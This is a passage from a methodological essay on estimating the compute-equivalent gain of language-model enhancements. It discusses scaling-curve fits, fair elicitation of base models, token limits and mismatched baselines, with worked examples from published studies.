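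Some curves are flat throughout. If an enhancement adds 3 points on a test where tenfold compute adds only 1, its CEG is 1,000. If tenfold compute adds half a point, the same enhancement has a CEG of a million. A very high CEG can therefore mean that scaling barely helps on that test, and readers can't tell unless the report also gives *d* and *m*. If scores fall as models grow, an improvement gets a CEG below 1, which is why chain-of-thought prompting has a CEG of 0.05 on AQuA.

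The most extreme case is a task that no plain model can do. A language model without a scaffold can't browse the web or run code, however long its training. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no CEG for many agents and suggested comparing agents with each other instead.

### Extra compute or saved compute

When an enhancement isn't worth the same factor at every size, the extra compute needed to match it differs from the compute it saves.

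Suppose plain models score 30 with 100 units of compute, 40 with 1,000 and 50 with 10,000, while enhanced models score 30 with 10 units and 50 with 100. At 100 units, the enhancement raises the score from 30 to 50. A plain model would need 10,000 units to reach 50, so the CEG is 100 by the survey's definition. But a developer satisfied with a score of 30 could use the enhancement to cut compute from 100 units to 10, a factor of only 10.

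Both figures are correct. They measure the horizontal distance between the same two curves at different heights, one at a score of 50 and the other at 30. The extra-compute figure is larger here because the enhancement helps large models more than small ones. If it helped small models more, the saving would be the larger figure.

Davidson and colleagues call the two definitions equally valid but warn against comparing a figure based on one with a figure based on the other. The difference matters in practice. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a training method whose compute advantage grows with scale, so no single factor describes it at every scale.

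Saved compute is often easier to measure because researchers can afford to train or enhance smaller models until one matches the plain model. Measuring extra compute may require a plain model much larger than any that exists. However, someone who wants to know how much an enhancement improves today's largest model needs the extra-compute figure, and a saving measured on smaller models is only indirect evidence for it.

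### How reliably scores follow compute

All of these calculations assume that plain models' scores follow a curve. The loss in pre-training, which measures how badly a model predicts text, falls quite regularly as compute grows, but benchmark scores change less regularly.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. They compared scores with pre-training loss, so the 39% doesn't apply exactly to training compute.

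Trends on the same task also differed between studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but rose steadily in another, which used different answer choices and differed in other details. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend because the models were too similar. A wider range of models did show a trend, so a curve that looks flat may only mean that the evaluator tested too narrow a range.

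Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple, using one recipe and a fixed ratio of text to parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted

−log(*Q*) = *A* / *C*^*α*

where *Q* is accuracy and *A* and *α* are constants. This also gives an S-shaped curve. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. They fitted the curve to models with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was only 2 points, though it reached 5.6 on GSM8K.

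Errors of this size are tolerable for a CEG. If a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 20 points, a 2-point error changes the CEG by about a quarter, and a 5.6-point error nearly doubles or halves it.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method fixed and left out scores within 5 points of chance. When they switched to a plainer collection of web text, scores on mathematics and code fell to chance. So scores can follow compute closely, but mainly when the training method and data mix stay the same.

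Scores track compute less regularly among released models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for thousands of open models on six benchmarks. Raw pre-trained models with more compute quite often scored lower than models with less. The best fine-tuned models were more regular. An S-curve drawn so that 98% of their scores fell below it predicted later models about as well as a more flexible curve did. On four of the six benchmarks, the curve stayed fairly stable from one period to the next, but on competition mathematics it kept rising. An evaluator who uses last year's curve for a mathematics test may therefore credit a new enhancement with progress that other developers had already made by other means.

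Estimates are also less reliable when they extrapolate far beyond the compute of the fitted models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used smaller models from the Pythia family to predict how the largest would do on GSM8K. With one attempt per problem, the forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to about a thirtieth. When the fit included only models below the threshold, the constants in the fitted curve were also unstable.

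A single inaccurate score can greatly distort a forecast over such distances, especially if it lies at either end of the fitted range, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows for straight-line fits. Take three plain models spaced tenfold apart in compute. If the largest scores 3 points too high by luck, a forecast for a model 100 times larger comes out 5.5 points too high. The same error in the middle model moves the forecast by 1 point. If an evaluator has money for only one extra test run, it is therefore best spent on the largest plain model.

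### Choosing a method and reporting the result

When a smaller enhanced model beats a larger plain one, a lower bound is the safest choice. It doesn't depend on an estimated slope, so "more than 67" for Minerva on MATH is much more believable than 1,700. But on a benchmark where scores barely rise with model size, a small model can beat a much larger one through luck or a trivial improvement, which makes the bound misleadingly large. Before using the pair, the evaluator should check that the larger plain model clearly outperforms the smaller plain one.

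A log-linear fit is reasonable when the enhanced score falls between the scores of plain models and those scores are well away from the floor and ceiling, but it is hard to defend otherwise. An S-curve can cover a wider range, as in Ho and Berg's estimate for reasoning models, but it has more constants, and few model families have enough plain models on both sides of the steep part to fit them.

A good fit doesn't show which curve is right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted straight lines and S-curves to scores from two reinforcement-learning runs. Over the range used for fitting, the two types of curve were often almost indistinguishable. When the runs were extended to nearly twice the compute, one stayed closer to the straight line, while the other leveled off as the S-curve predicted. The study varied reinforcement-learning compute, not pre-training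 compute, but the same problem applies to any curve extended beyond its data.

An evaluator who extrapolates should fit both shapes and report both CEG estimates. The choice of shape hardly matters if the estimates are 8 and 12, but if they are 40 and 3,000, the data don't determine the CEG.

The range should also reflect noise in the scores and uncertainty about training compute. A practical way to estimate it is to resample the test questions and the plain models many times, vary the compute estimates, and recalculate the CEG each time. Krajewski and colleagues recommend resampling for score forecasts, for which they gave average errors but no calibrated intervals. The range should be stated as factors, such as "about 8, probably 4 to 20", because errors in a CEG multiply. A range written as "8 ± 12" would include negative compute. The report should also give the score gain, the slope and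 the distance from the largest plain model, so that readers can redo the conversion with a different slope.

It is better to give no CEG when the plain models' scores are indistinguishable from chance, have leveled off below the enhanced score, or don't clearly rise with compute. The same is true when a plain model would need more than about 100 times the compute of the largest one tested to match the enhanced score. That limit is only a rough guide because it comes from one model family on one benchmark, but it would rule out a CEG of 1,200,000 from a set of models spanning a factor of 67. The evaluator can still report the gain in points, and a lower bound on the CEG if there is a sound one.

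## Eliciting the base model with equal effort

If researchers test the base model badly, almost any enhancement looks good. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem but gets no credit because it writes the answer in plain text and the scoring program only accepts boxed answers. A little training teaches it to box its answers, and its score jumps although its mathematics is no better. A CEG calculated from that jump would mostly measure how much pre-training a model needs to learn the answer format.

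### What a bad setup costs

Besides format, sampling settings and hardware can affect scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine open models on three mathematics tests under different settings. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, changed scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which cuts off the least likely tokens, changed them by up to 8. Running the same model on different computers changed one score by 8 points.

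Some of this is noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points, and scores varied a lot between runs that differed only in random seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

But settings also have real effects, and these differ from model to model. Instruction-tuned models do worse without their chat template, the markup that separates the user's message from the reply, while some raw pre-trained models may do better without one. The Alice AI Team at Yandex had the same problem when it compared its new base model with rivals in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base solved 38.1% of problems after one worked demonstration but close to zero without any. Yandex's own model solved 50.5% with the demonstration and 60.4% without it. The sampling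 settings also changed. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore put some models at a disadvantage.

The limit on answer length matters too, because a model that runs out of tokens before answering scores zero. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models trained with reinforcement learning against the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished within the limit. Yang then selected problems where the trained models had done better at the 4,000-token limit. The trained models scored 68% on these and the starting models 44%, but with 64,000 tokens the starting models reached 80%.

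Tight token limits can also hurt the enhanced model. Reinforcement learning lengthened Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's answers so much that the share it finished within about 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%. Yang's rule is to compare the two models at or above the token limit used in training. Sixteen of the 20 starting models finished at least 93% of their physics answers at that limit. In all sixteen cases, the trained model's finished answers were still correct more often, so a fair limit reduced the gains but did not eliminate them.

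### Seven papers with low starting scores

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below its score in official releases or standardized tests. The likely causes were wrong answer formats, poor parsing, unsuitable temperatures, short token limits and missing demonstrations. In quite a few cases, the starting model scored higher in a proper test than the trained model did in the paper.

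The best known of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding its answers at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Graphcore's short review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, notes that the starting score may have been about 15 points too low. Another of the seven trained a smaller Qwen model on a single problem and reported that its score doubled. The table compares both papers' results with the starting scores that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured.

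| Training on MATH-500 | Starting score in the paper | Standardized starting score | Score after training | Gain in the paper | Gain over the standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, 7B model | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Correct rewards, 7B model | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| One training problem, 1.5B model | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

If a tenfold increase in compute added 20 points on this test, the CEG of random rewards would drop from about 12 to 2. The higher starting score for the 7B model is quite credible, because two other teams measured it at 64.8% (*Absolute Zero*) and 63.6% (*SimpleRL-Zoo*). *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team itself, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training on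 random rewards did.

The last column of the table isn't a clean measurement, though, because it subtracts one team's starting score from another team's trained score. A better setup might have raised the trained model's score too, in which case the true gain would be larger than the table suggests. Chandak and colleagues couldn't settle this because, as far as they knew, nobody had released the trained models. Their critique shows that the gains are very uncertain, not that they are zero. A low starting score doesn't prove there was an error, either. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes this point about its own Qwen3 scores, which are lower than Qwen's, and provides a script that reproduces them.

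Hochlehnert and colleagues avoided the problem by testing starting models and trained models in one setup, with the settings tuned separately for each method. Reinforcement learning still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three trained versions scoring between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for the starting model. The gains were much smaller for models that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over one such model, but in the retest on AIME 2024, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% and the starting model scored 28.7%. Of the methods tried on that model, only DeepScaleR gave robust gains across the tests.

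Even a standardized test can understate a base model's ability. In the same study, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500 before Qwen's instruction tuning and 57.5% after it. Instruction tuning seems unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics, and a problem with format more plausibly explains much of the gap.

Researchers in other fields make the same mistake. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked at 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain equations faster than ordinary numerical methods. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), 60 of those papers under-reported how well the ordinary methods perform. This is unsurprising, since people spend months improving their own method and have little reason to spend as long on its rival.

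### What a few lost points do to the estimate

On a hypothetical benchmark, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. The base model scores 30 and the enhanced model scores 60. This 30-point gain is equivalent to three tenfold increases in compute, so the CEG is 1,000.

Now suppose that better prompts and parsing would raise every plain model's score by 15 points. They do nothing for the enhanced model, because the enhancement has already taught it the right format. The base model then scores 45, the gain is 15 points, and

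CEG = 10^(15/10) ≈ 32

Bad elicitation accounted for half the points, but removing it cuts the CEG by 97%.

The result is less predictable if the evaluator elicits some plain models well and others badly, because this also changes the slope. Suppose the slope comes from the base model and a smaller model trained with a hundredth of the compute:

| Plain models elicited well | Smaller model | Base model | Points per tenfold compute | Gain from the enhancement | CEG |
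|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Both | 25 | 45 | 10 | 15 | 32 |
| Only the base model | 10 | 45 | 17.5 | 15 | 7 |
| Only the smaller model | 25 | 30 | 2.5 | 30 | 10¹² |

If only the base model is elicited carefully, compute seems to help more than it does, and the CEG comes out too low. Carefully eliciting only the smaller model makes compute seem almost useless and the CEG far too high. A CEG of a trillion would be obviously wrong, but a smaller error of the same kind could easily go unnoticed. For example, if the smaller model gained 5 extra points from careful elicitation and the base model gained none, the CEG would be 10,000.

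Only one of these errors can affect the lower-bound method, in which a small enhanced model has to beat a larger plain one. The method doesn't use the smaller plain model's score, so the only risk is that the larger plain model scores too low, which can only make the bound too high. In the GSM8K example, the small model won only narrowly, so slightly better elicitation of the large model could have removed the bound of 26.

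### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measured the effect of elicitation in March 2024. The models are now very old, but METR was unusually open about how much work it put into each one.

METR tested GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and research questions, and allowed 500,000 tokens per task. The GPT-4 base model, in a simple scaffold with a short demonstration in the prompt, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's post-trained version from June 2023 reached 30% with the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but this 8-point gain wasn't statistically significant.

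In METR's best scaffold, switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 helped about as much as OpenAI's post-training had. METR didn't calculate a CEG, but if GPT-4 had about ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, as Davidson and colleagues guessed, then on these tasks the CEG was roughly 10 for OpenAI's post-training and about 2 for METR's additions.

Uneven effort biases the first figure in both directions. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so its 5% score is probably too low, which makes the post-training gain look too large. METR also developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 and transferred them to GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 probably scored too low as well. That exaggerates the effect of compute and makes the CEG too small.

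Either error could be large. If more elicitation work would have given the raw GPT-4 another 10 points, the gain would shrink from about 26 points to 16 and the CEG from 10 to about 4. If more work would have given GPT-3.5 another 10 points instead, the CEG would rise to about 42. With both corrections the CEG would be 10 again, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel exactly.

METR concluded that it is important to fine-tune a model for instruction following and basic agency before testing it. It also concluded, tentatively, that large further gains are hard to get after that. The second conclusion is weaker because METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service and did not try many obvious techniques.

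### Reasoning without further training

Studies from October 2026 show that some base models need little help to score well. The Olmo-3-7B base model scores 42% on MATH-500 without a fixed opening to its answers. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of every answer (a period with a blank line, then the word "Okay"). The score rose to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. A different opening, which began with "Alright", raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%.

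Wang and colleagues found these openings without looking at any correct answers. They listed the 20 openings the model was most likely to produce, had it answer 30 training problems 16 times with each, and kept the opening whose answers agreed most often. For Olmo, the chosen opening came within 1.1 points of the best of the 500 they tested. It also made answers about 40% longer, but it still helped when they cut all answers off at the same length.

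This comes from the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's pre-training. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, the accuracy of answers that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the best opening for one model suits another, and older models trained on few such examples may have no opening that works nearly as well.

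Eliciting the base model works less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of that gain. Power sampling, which favors answers to which the model already assigns high probability, recovered none of it, although it had helped somewhat on MATH-500. Forcing the model to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, made the score much worse. Using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed recovered about 90% of the gain and changed only about 4% of tokens, but this method requires having the trained model.

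The two studies differ in more than problem difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model and allowed about 8,000 tokens, while the other study allowed nearly 32,000. The strength of the reinforcement learning also matters, because a good prompt can easily match a weak training run. Still, it seems reasonable to conclude that the base model could have achieved a large part of the gain on easier mathematics without the training, and that training contributes more on hard problems.

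A comparison can also favor the base model too much. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had further reinforcement learning, by the share of AIME problems that each solves at least once in many attempts. Qwen3-4B matched the further-trained version when Qwen3-4B's attempts covered a range of temperatures from 0 to 1.4. The further-trained version ran only at 1.4, so it didn't get the same search over temperatures. Solving a problem once in many attempts also helps only if someone can tell which attempt is right.

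Running both models at the temperature that works best for the trained model would be unfair to the base model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the base model's scores fell at temperatures above 1.0, while the trained model's stayed fairly stable. The researchers used 0.6, at which both did well.

### Preparing every model for the test

A more thorough remedy is to train every model briefly for the test before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed giving every model the same fine-tuning on relevant examples. Otherwise, a newer model may score higher just because it has seen more tasks of the same kind. The Alice AI Team does something similar for agent tests, fine-tuning all the base models on one dataset first.

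Choosing the examples is difficult because the choice affects the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one solved problem. They first train the model on that problem with reinforcement learning, which teaches it the format. They then train it on the test questions without using their answers, rewarding each answer that matches the most common one among the model's 32 attempts.

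Before this preparation, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared, though one version, fine-tuned on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead. The effect on a small Llama model was even larger. Its base score on MATH-500 rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, and the lead of its trained version shrank from 49.4 points to less than 6.

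Because practicing on the test questions could inflate scores, Wang and Heckel also prepared models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost identical. Preparation also raised the correlation between model rankings on two mathematics tests from 0.58 to 0.91, which suggests that it removes something specific to each test. In one example, preparation took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on examples. It doesn't suit programming, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to correctness.

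The results are less decisive than they look. The scores before preparation came from earlier papers with other setups, so part of the change may not be due to preparation. Answers were limited to about 3,000 tokens, which probably lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

The more fundamental problem is that the preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics. If that is also the enhancement under study, the prepared base model has already received a small amount of it. The vanishing lead then shows that a small amount works about as well as a large amount on these tests, not that reinforcement learning adds nothing.

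### Where elicitation should stop

Eliciting a base model also enhances it, so a better prompt or temperature has its own CEG. An evaluator who keeps improving the base model will eventually add something very close to the technique under study, and the technique's CEG will drop towards 1.

One possible rule allows any method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. This is easy to check, but it is a convention that doesn't reflect any deep difference. Wang and colleagues also made a small edit to the base model's parameters that made the good opening more likely, and it had a similar effect to typing the opening in. The rule would count typing the opening as elicitation and the edit as an enhancement, even though they change the model's behavior in a similar way.

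A more attractive rule is that elicitation may tell the model what to do but not how to do it. This rule clearly allows asking for a boxed answer and clearly forbids fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. But it doesn't settle whether the prompt may include a few solved examples, because they show the model both the format and the method, and nobody can cleanly separate the two.

It is better to start from the question that the CEG is supposed to answer, because different questions need different baselines.

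| Baseline | What the base model gets | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | A raw pre-trained model with a default prompt and settings | How much has everything after pre-training added, including the right format? |
| Equal effort | The same search for good prompts and settings as the enhanced model | How much does the technique add to what careful testing would find anyway? |
| Best known | Every known method except the technique under study | Does the technique make anything possible that was out of reach before? |

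For Olmo-3-7B, reinforcement learning added 33 points on MATH-500 over the raw baseline, but nothing over the base model with the best opening that the search found. An equal-effort comparison would run the same search on the trained model. This might improve its score little, because the trained model already begins with the good opening about 65% of the time, up from 14% before training.

The raw baseline is the easiest to misuse. It can be used to describe the total effect of post-training on what an ordinary user gets, and a technique that saves users from having to find the right opening for a prompt is valuable. But the result depends heavily on incidental details of formatting, so it provides little evidence about any one technique.

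By default, a technique should be credited with progress only after the base model has been tested with as much effort as the enhanced model. "Effort" has to mean the work of testing, because a reinforcement-learning run may take thousands of hours of computer time, and using as much on prompts for the base model would usually be pointless. The computer time used for the enhancement should be reported separately, next to the CEG.

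The strongest known baseline is the right one for testing whether a new technique raises the limit of what people can do with a model. It needs a date because people find better methods over time. Few people in 2022 would have thought of searching for two opening tokens, so a CEG measured against that year's best baseline could be much higher than one measured now on the same models, even though both figures would be correct.

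### Recording the effort

An evaluator can make an equal-effort comparison checkable by keeping a record along these lines:

1. Before testing, write down which baseline the comparison uses and which methods count as part of the enhancement. The base model may not use those methods.
2. Give the enhanced model and every plain model on the scaling curve the same budget, such as 20 prompts and 5 temperatures. Choose the best combination for each model on practice problems that aren't in the test.
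3. Set a token limit at which nearly all answers finish, and no lower than the limit used in training.
4. Read a sample of each model's failures and count how many are wrong answers, how many the scoring program misread and how many ran out of tokens. Fix the last two kinds before going on.
5. Compare each plain model's score with its developer's published score, and explain any large difference.
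6. Record the hours of work, the settings tried and the scores after each round. Stop when a further round of the same size changes the scores by less than the noise between runs.
7. Publish the prompts, the scoring code and the models' answers, so that others can test whether the base model could have done better.

The second step deliberately allows different settings for different models. Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend choosing settings for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks so that nobody can tune them to each test.

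For the invented benchmark above, such a record might look like this:

| Round | Smaller model | Base model | Enhanced model | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 10 | 30 | 58 | 630 |
| Parsing and token limit fixed | 16 | 37 | 59 | 120 |
| First 10 prompts | 23 | 44 | 60 | 33 |
| Next 10 prompts | 25 | 45 | 60 | 32 |

Fixing the parsing and the token limit alone cut the CEG by about 80%. The last ten prompts hardly changed it, so trying more would probably make little difference. A reader who sees only the first row could not tell that its estimate was about 20 times too high.

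## Matching the baseline

A comparison can be unfair even when the evaluator has elicited every model with equal care. The plain models may belong to a different family from the enhanced one, their training may have used compute inefficiently, or they may already have part of the enhancement. Any of these mismatches can change a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) severalfold.

### Two estimates for chain-of-thought prompting

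Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting twice, from two families of models, and got very different answers.

The survey's first estimate used experiments by Wei and colleagues on Google's PaLM models, with a few examples of worked reasoning in the prompt. On two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and MAWPS, this chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling to 540 billion parameters did. Google had trained both models on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times as much compute, and the CEG is about 9. A test of common sense about sports gave the same figure. On the letter-joining puzzle, the prompt improved the 8-billion-parameter model more than scaling to 540 billion did, so the CEG is more than 67. Gains on the other mathematics and common-sense tests were smaller, but the survey's summary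 table lists only "> 9 on many benchmarks".

The second estimate used models from Anthropic. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer, and measured accuracy with and without that reasoning on eight multiple-choice tests. Davidson and colleagues drew a line through the scores without reasoning of the models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, then found the model size at which the line reached the 52-billion-parameter model's score with reasoning. The table lists their estimates alongside the scores of a 175-billion-parameter model of the same kind.

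| Test | 175-billion model, direct answer | 175-billion model, with reasoning | CEG at 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.05 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 1.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 1.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82 | 84 | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 1.5 |
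| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 1.4 |

The figure for AQuA is meaningless because the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one. Reasoning actually helped the 175-billion-parameter model most on this test.

The CEG of 2 for HellaSwag is also suspicious, because reasoning lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score by almost 5 points. Reasoning may have helped the 52-billion-parameter model, but the formula also gives a CEG above 1 when reasoning and extra size both lower the score, because the two minus signs cancel.

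### Undertrained models or different tasks

Davidson and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the less mathematical tests and partly to undertraining (too little text for a model's size). Google trained every PaLM model on 780 billion tokens, which is about 98 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 13 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest. The usual rule of thumb is about 20.

To see what undertraining does to a CEG, call a model's waste its actual training compute divided by the least compute that would have reached the same score. The lower bound should then be

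corrected bound = compute ratio × (waste of the smaller model / waste of the larger model)

If the 540-billion-parameter model used three times the compute it needed and the 62-billion-parameter model wasted none, a bound of 9 should be 3. If instead the small model was overtrained, using twice the compute it needed, and the large one wasted none, the bound should be 18. Developers now often overtrain small models on purpose because small models are cheaper to run, so this kind of underestimate may have become more common.

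Undertraining probably explains only part of the gap. The largest PaLM model would have to have wasted five-sixths of its compute to bring a CEG of 9 down to 1.5, a typical value in the second set, and about 98% to bring down a CEG of 67 to the same value. The PaLM results also varied a lot between tests, even though every test used the same undertrained models.

There is also little evidence that Anthropic's models were much better trained. Lanham and colleagues give few details of the pre-training, and Davidson and colleagues infer that it was better from the date of the Lanham paper, which came out well after researchers learned to balance model size and training text better. But their calculation also assumes that the 52-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models were trained on the same number of tokens. If so, at most one of them can have had the efficient ratio of tokens to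 parameters.

The difference in tasks therefore seems the more important explanation. There were also other differences, since Anthropic had already fine-tuned its models as assistants, the prompt was a single phrase instead of worked examples, and the plain model scored 96% on ARC Easy, which left almost no room for a gain. Running both families on the same tests with the same prompts would settle the question, but the survey had no such data.

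### Orca and ChatGPT

Comparing models from different families makes it even harder to say what caused a difference in performance. Orca is a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, so Davidson and colleagues used the ratio of the two models' training compute as the CEG.

The estimate of Orca's gain relies on a guess about ChatGPT's training compute, which was assumed to be more than GPT-3's (3 × 10²³ FLOP) and less than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4. These bounds are about 4 and 24 times Orca's compute, and the estimate uses their geometric midpoint, about 10. The range would be a better summary than the midpoint, though it covers only the uncertainty about compute.

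The models also had different architectures and training data. If Meta's data were better than OpenAI's, part of the CEG comes from the data rather than the fine-tuning. But LLaMA was trained on about 77 tokens per parameter, so it was probably overtrained, which would make the CEG too low. OpenAI had also already fine-tuned ChatGPT to follow instructions. Some of these errors raise the CEG and others lower it, and nobody can work out their sizes from published figures. Comparing against larger LLaMA models with ordinary instruction tuning would have avoided most of them.

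Orca's fine-tuning also requires a larger, better model as a teacher, so its CEG doesn't indicate how much the technique could improve the best models.

### What counts as "without the enhancement"

In another enhancement from the survey, Haluptzok and colleagues had language models write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions, and fine-tuned the models on the ones that worked. For the smallest model, this helped more than switching to a model with 22 times the training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the CEG above 22. But the baseline models had no fine-tuning for code, and almost any sensible fine-tuning on code would have helped them.

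A separate experiment provides a stronger baseline. A small model solved 7.5% of problems without fine-tuning, 21.5% after fine-tuning on a larger model's unchecked solutions, and 38.2% after fine-tuning on solutions checked with a Python interpreter. So almost half of the 30.7-point gain didn't depend on the checking. If a tenfold increase in compute added 20 points on this test, the CEG of fine-tuning on checked solutions would be about 34 relative to the model without fine-tuning, and about 7 relative to the one fine-tuned on unchecked solutions.

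Both figures could be useful. The higher one measures the value of the whole procedure to someone who has done nothing to improve their model's coding, and the lower one measures the value of checking the solutions. But it is a mistake to compare CEGs that have different kinds of baseline. The survey gives a set of techniques used in AlphaCode, a programming system, a CEG of only about 6, but the baseline model there had already been fine-tuned on coding problems and could filter a thousand candidate programs with tests, so the small CEG doesn't make self-generated puzzles the better technique.

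### Models that reason without being asked

A plain model can also use the enhancement without being prompted to. To measure the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, researchers usually ask the model for its answer alone and treat the reply as a direct answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning.

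They tested how much this matters on 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. Each model answered every question in three ways:

- With chain-of-thought, the prompt told the model to think step by step.
- In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working.
- In the forced baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

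Ariel and colleagues repeated all this with 24 prompt templates and counted a requested answer as long if it exceeded 16 tokens. They then used another language model to identify which answers in a sample contained a step of reasoning. For each pair of models, they also checked whether the same model gained more from chain-of-thought under both baselines.

| Benchmark | Requested answers that were long | Long answers with a reasoning step | Pairs of models whose order changed |
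|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43% | 63% | 20% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 43% | 68% | 21% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 32% | 44% | 18% |

For about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline therefore changed which model gained more. Changing only the template had a much smaller effect, and 92% to 96% of pairs had the same order under two random templates.

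Long answers mattered because they were nearly as accurate as chain-of-thought answers. On MATH-500, long answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers on the same questions. Long answers therefore already gave the supposedly plain models about 70% of the accuracy gain from chain of thought.

The effect was large for the most accurate model in the study, the commercial Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, which gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. Chain-of-thought raised its score by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 over the forced one. Ariel and colleagues didn't calculate CEGs, but if a tenfold increase in compute added 20 points, these gains would correspond to CEGs of about 1.4 and 6.

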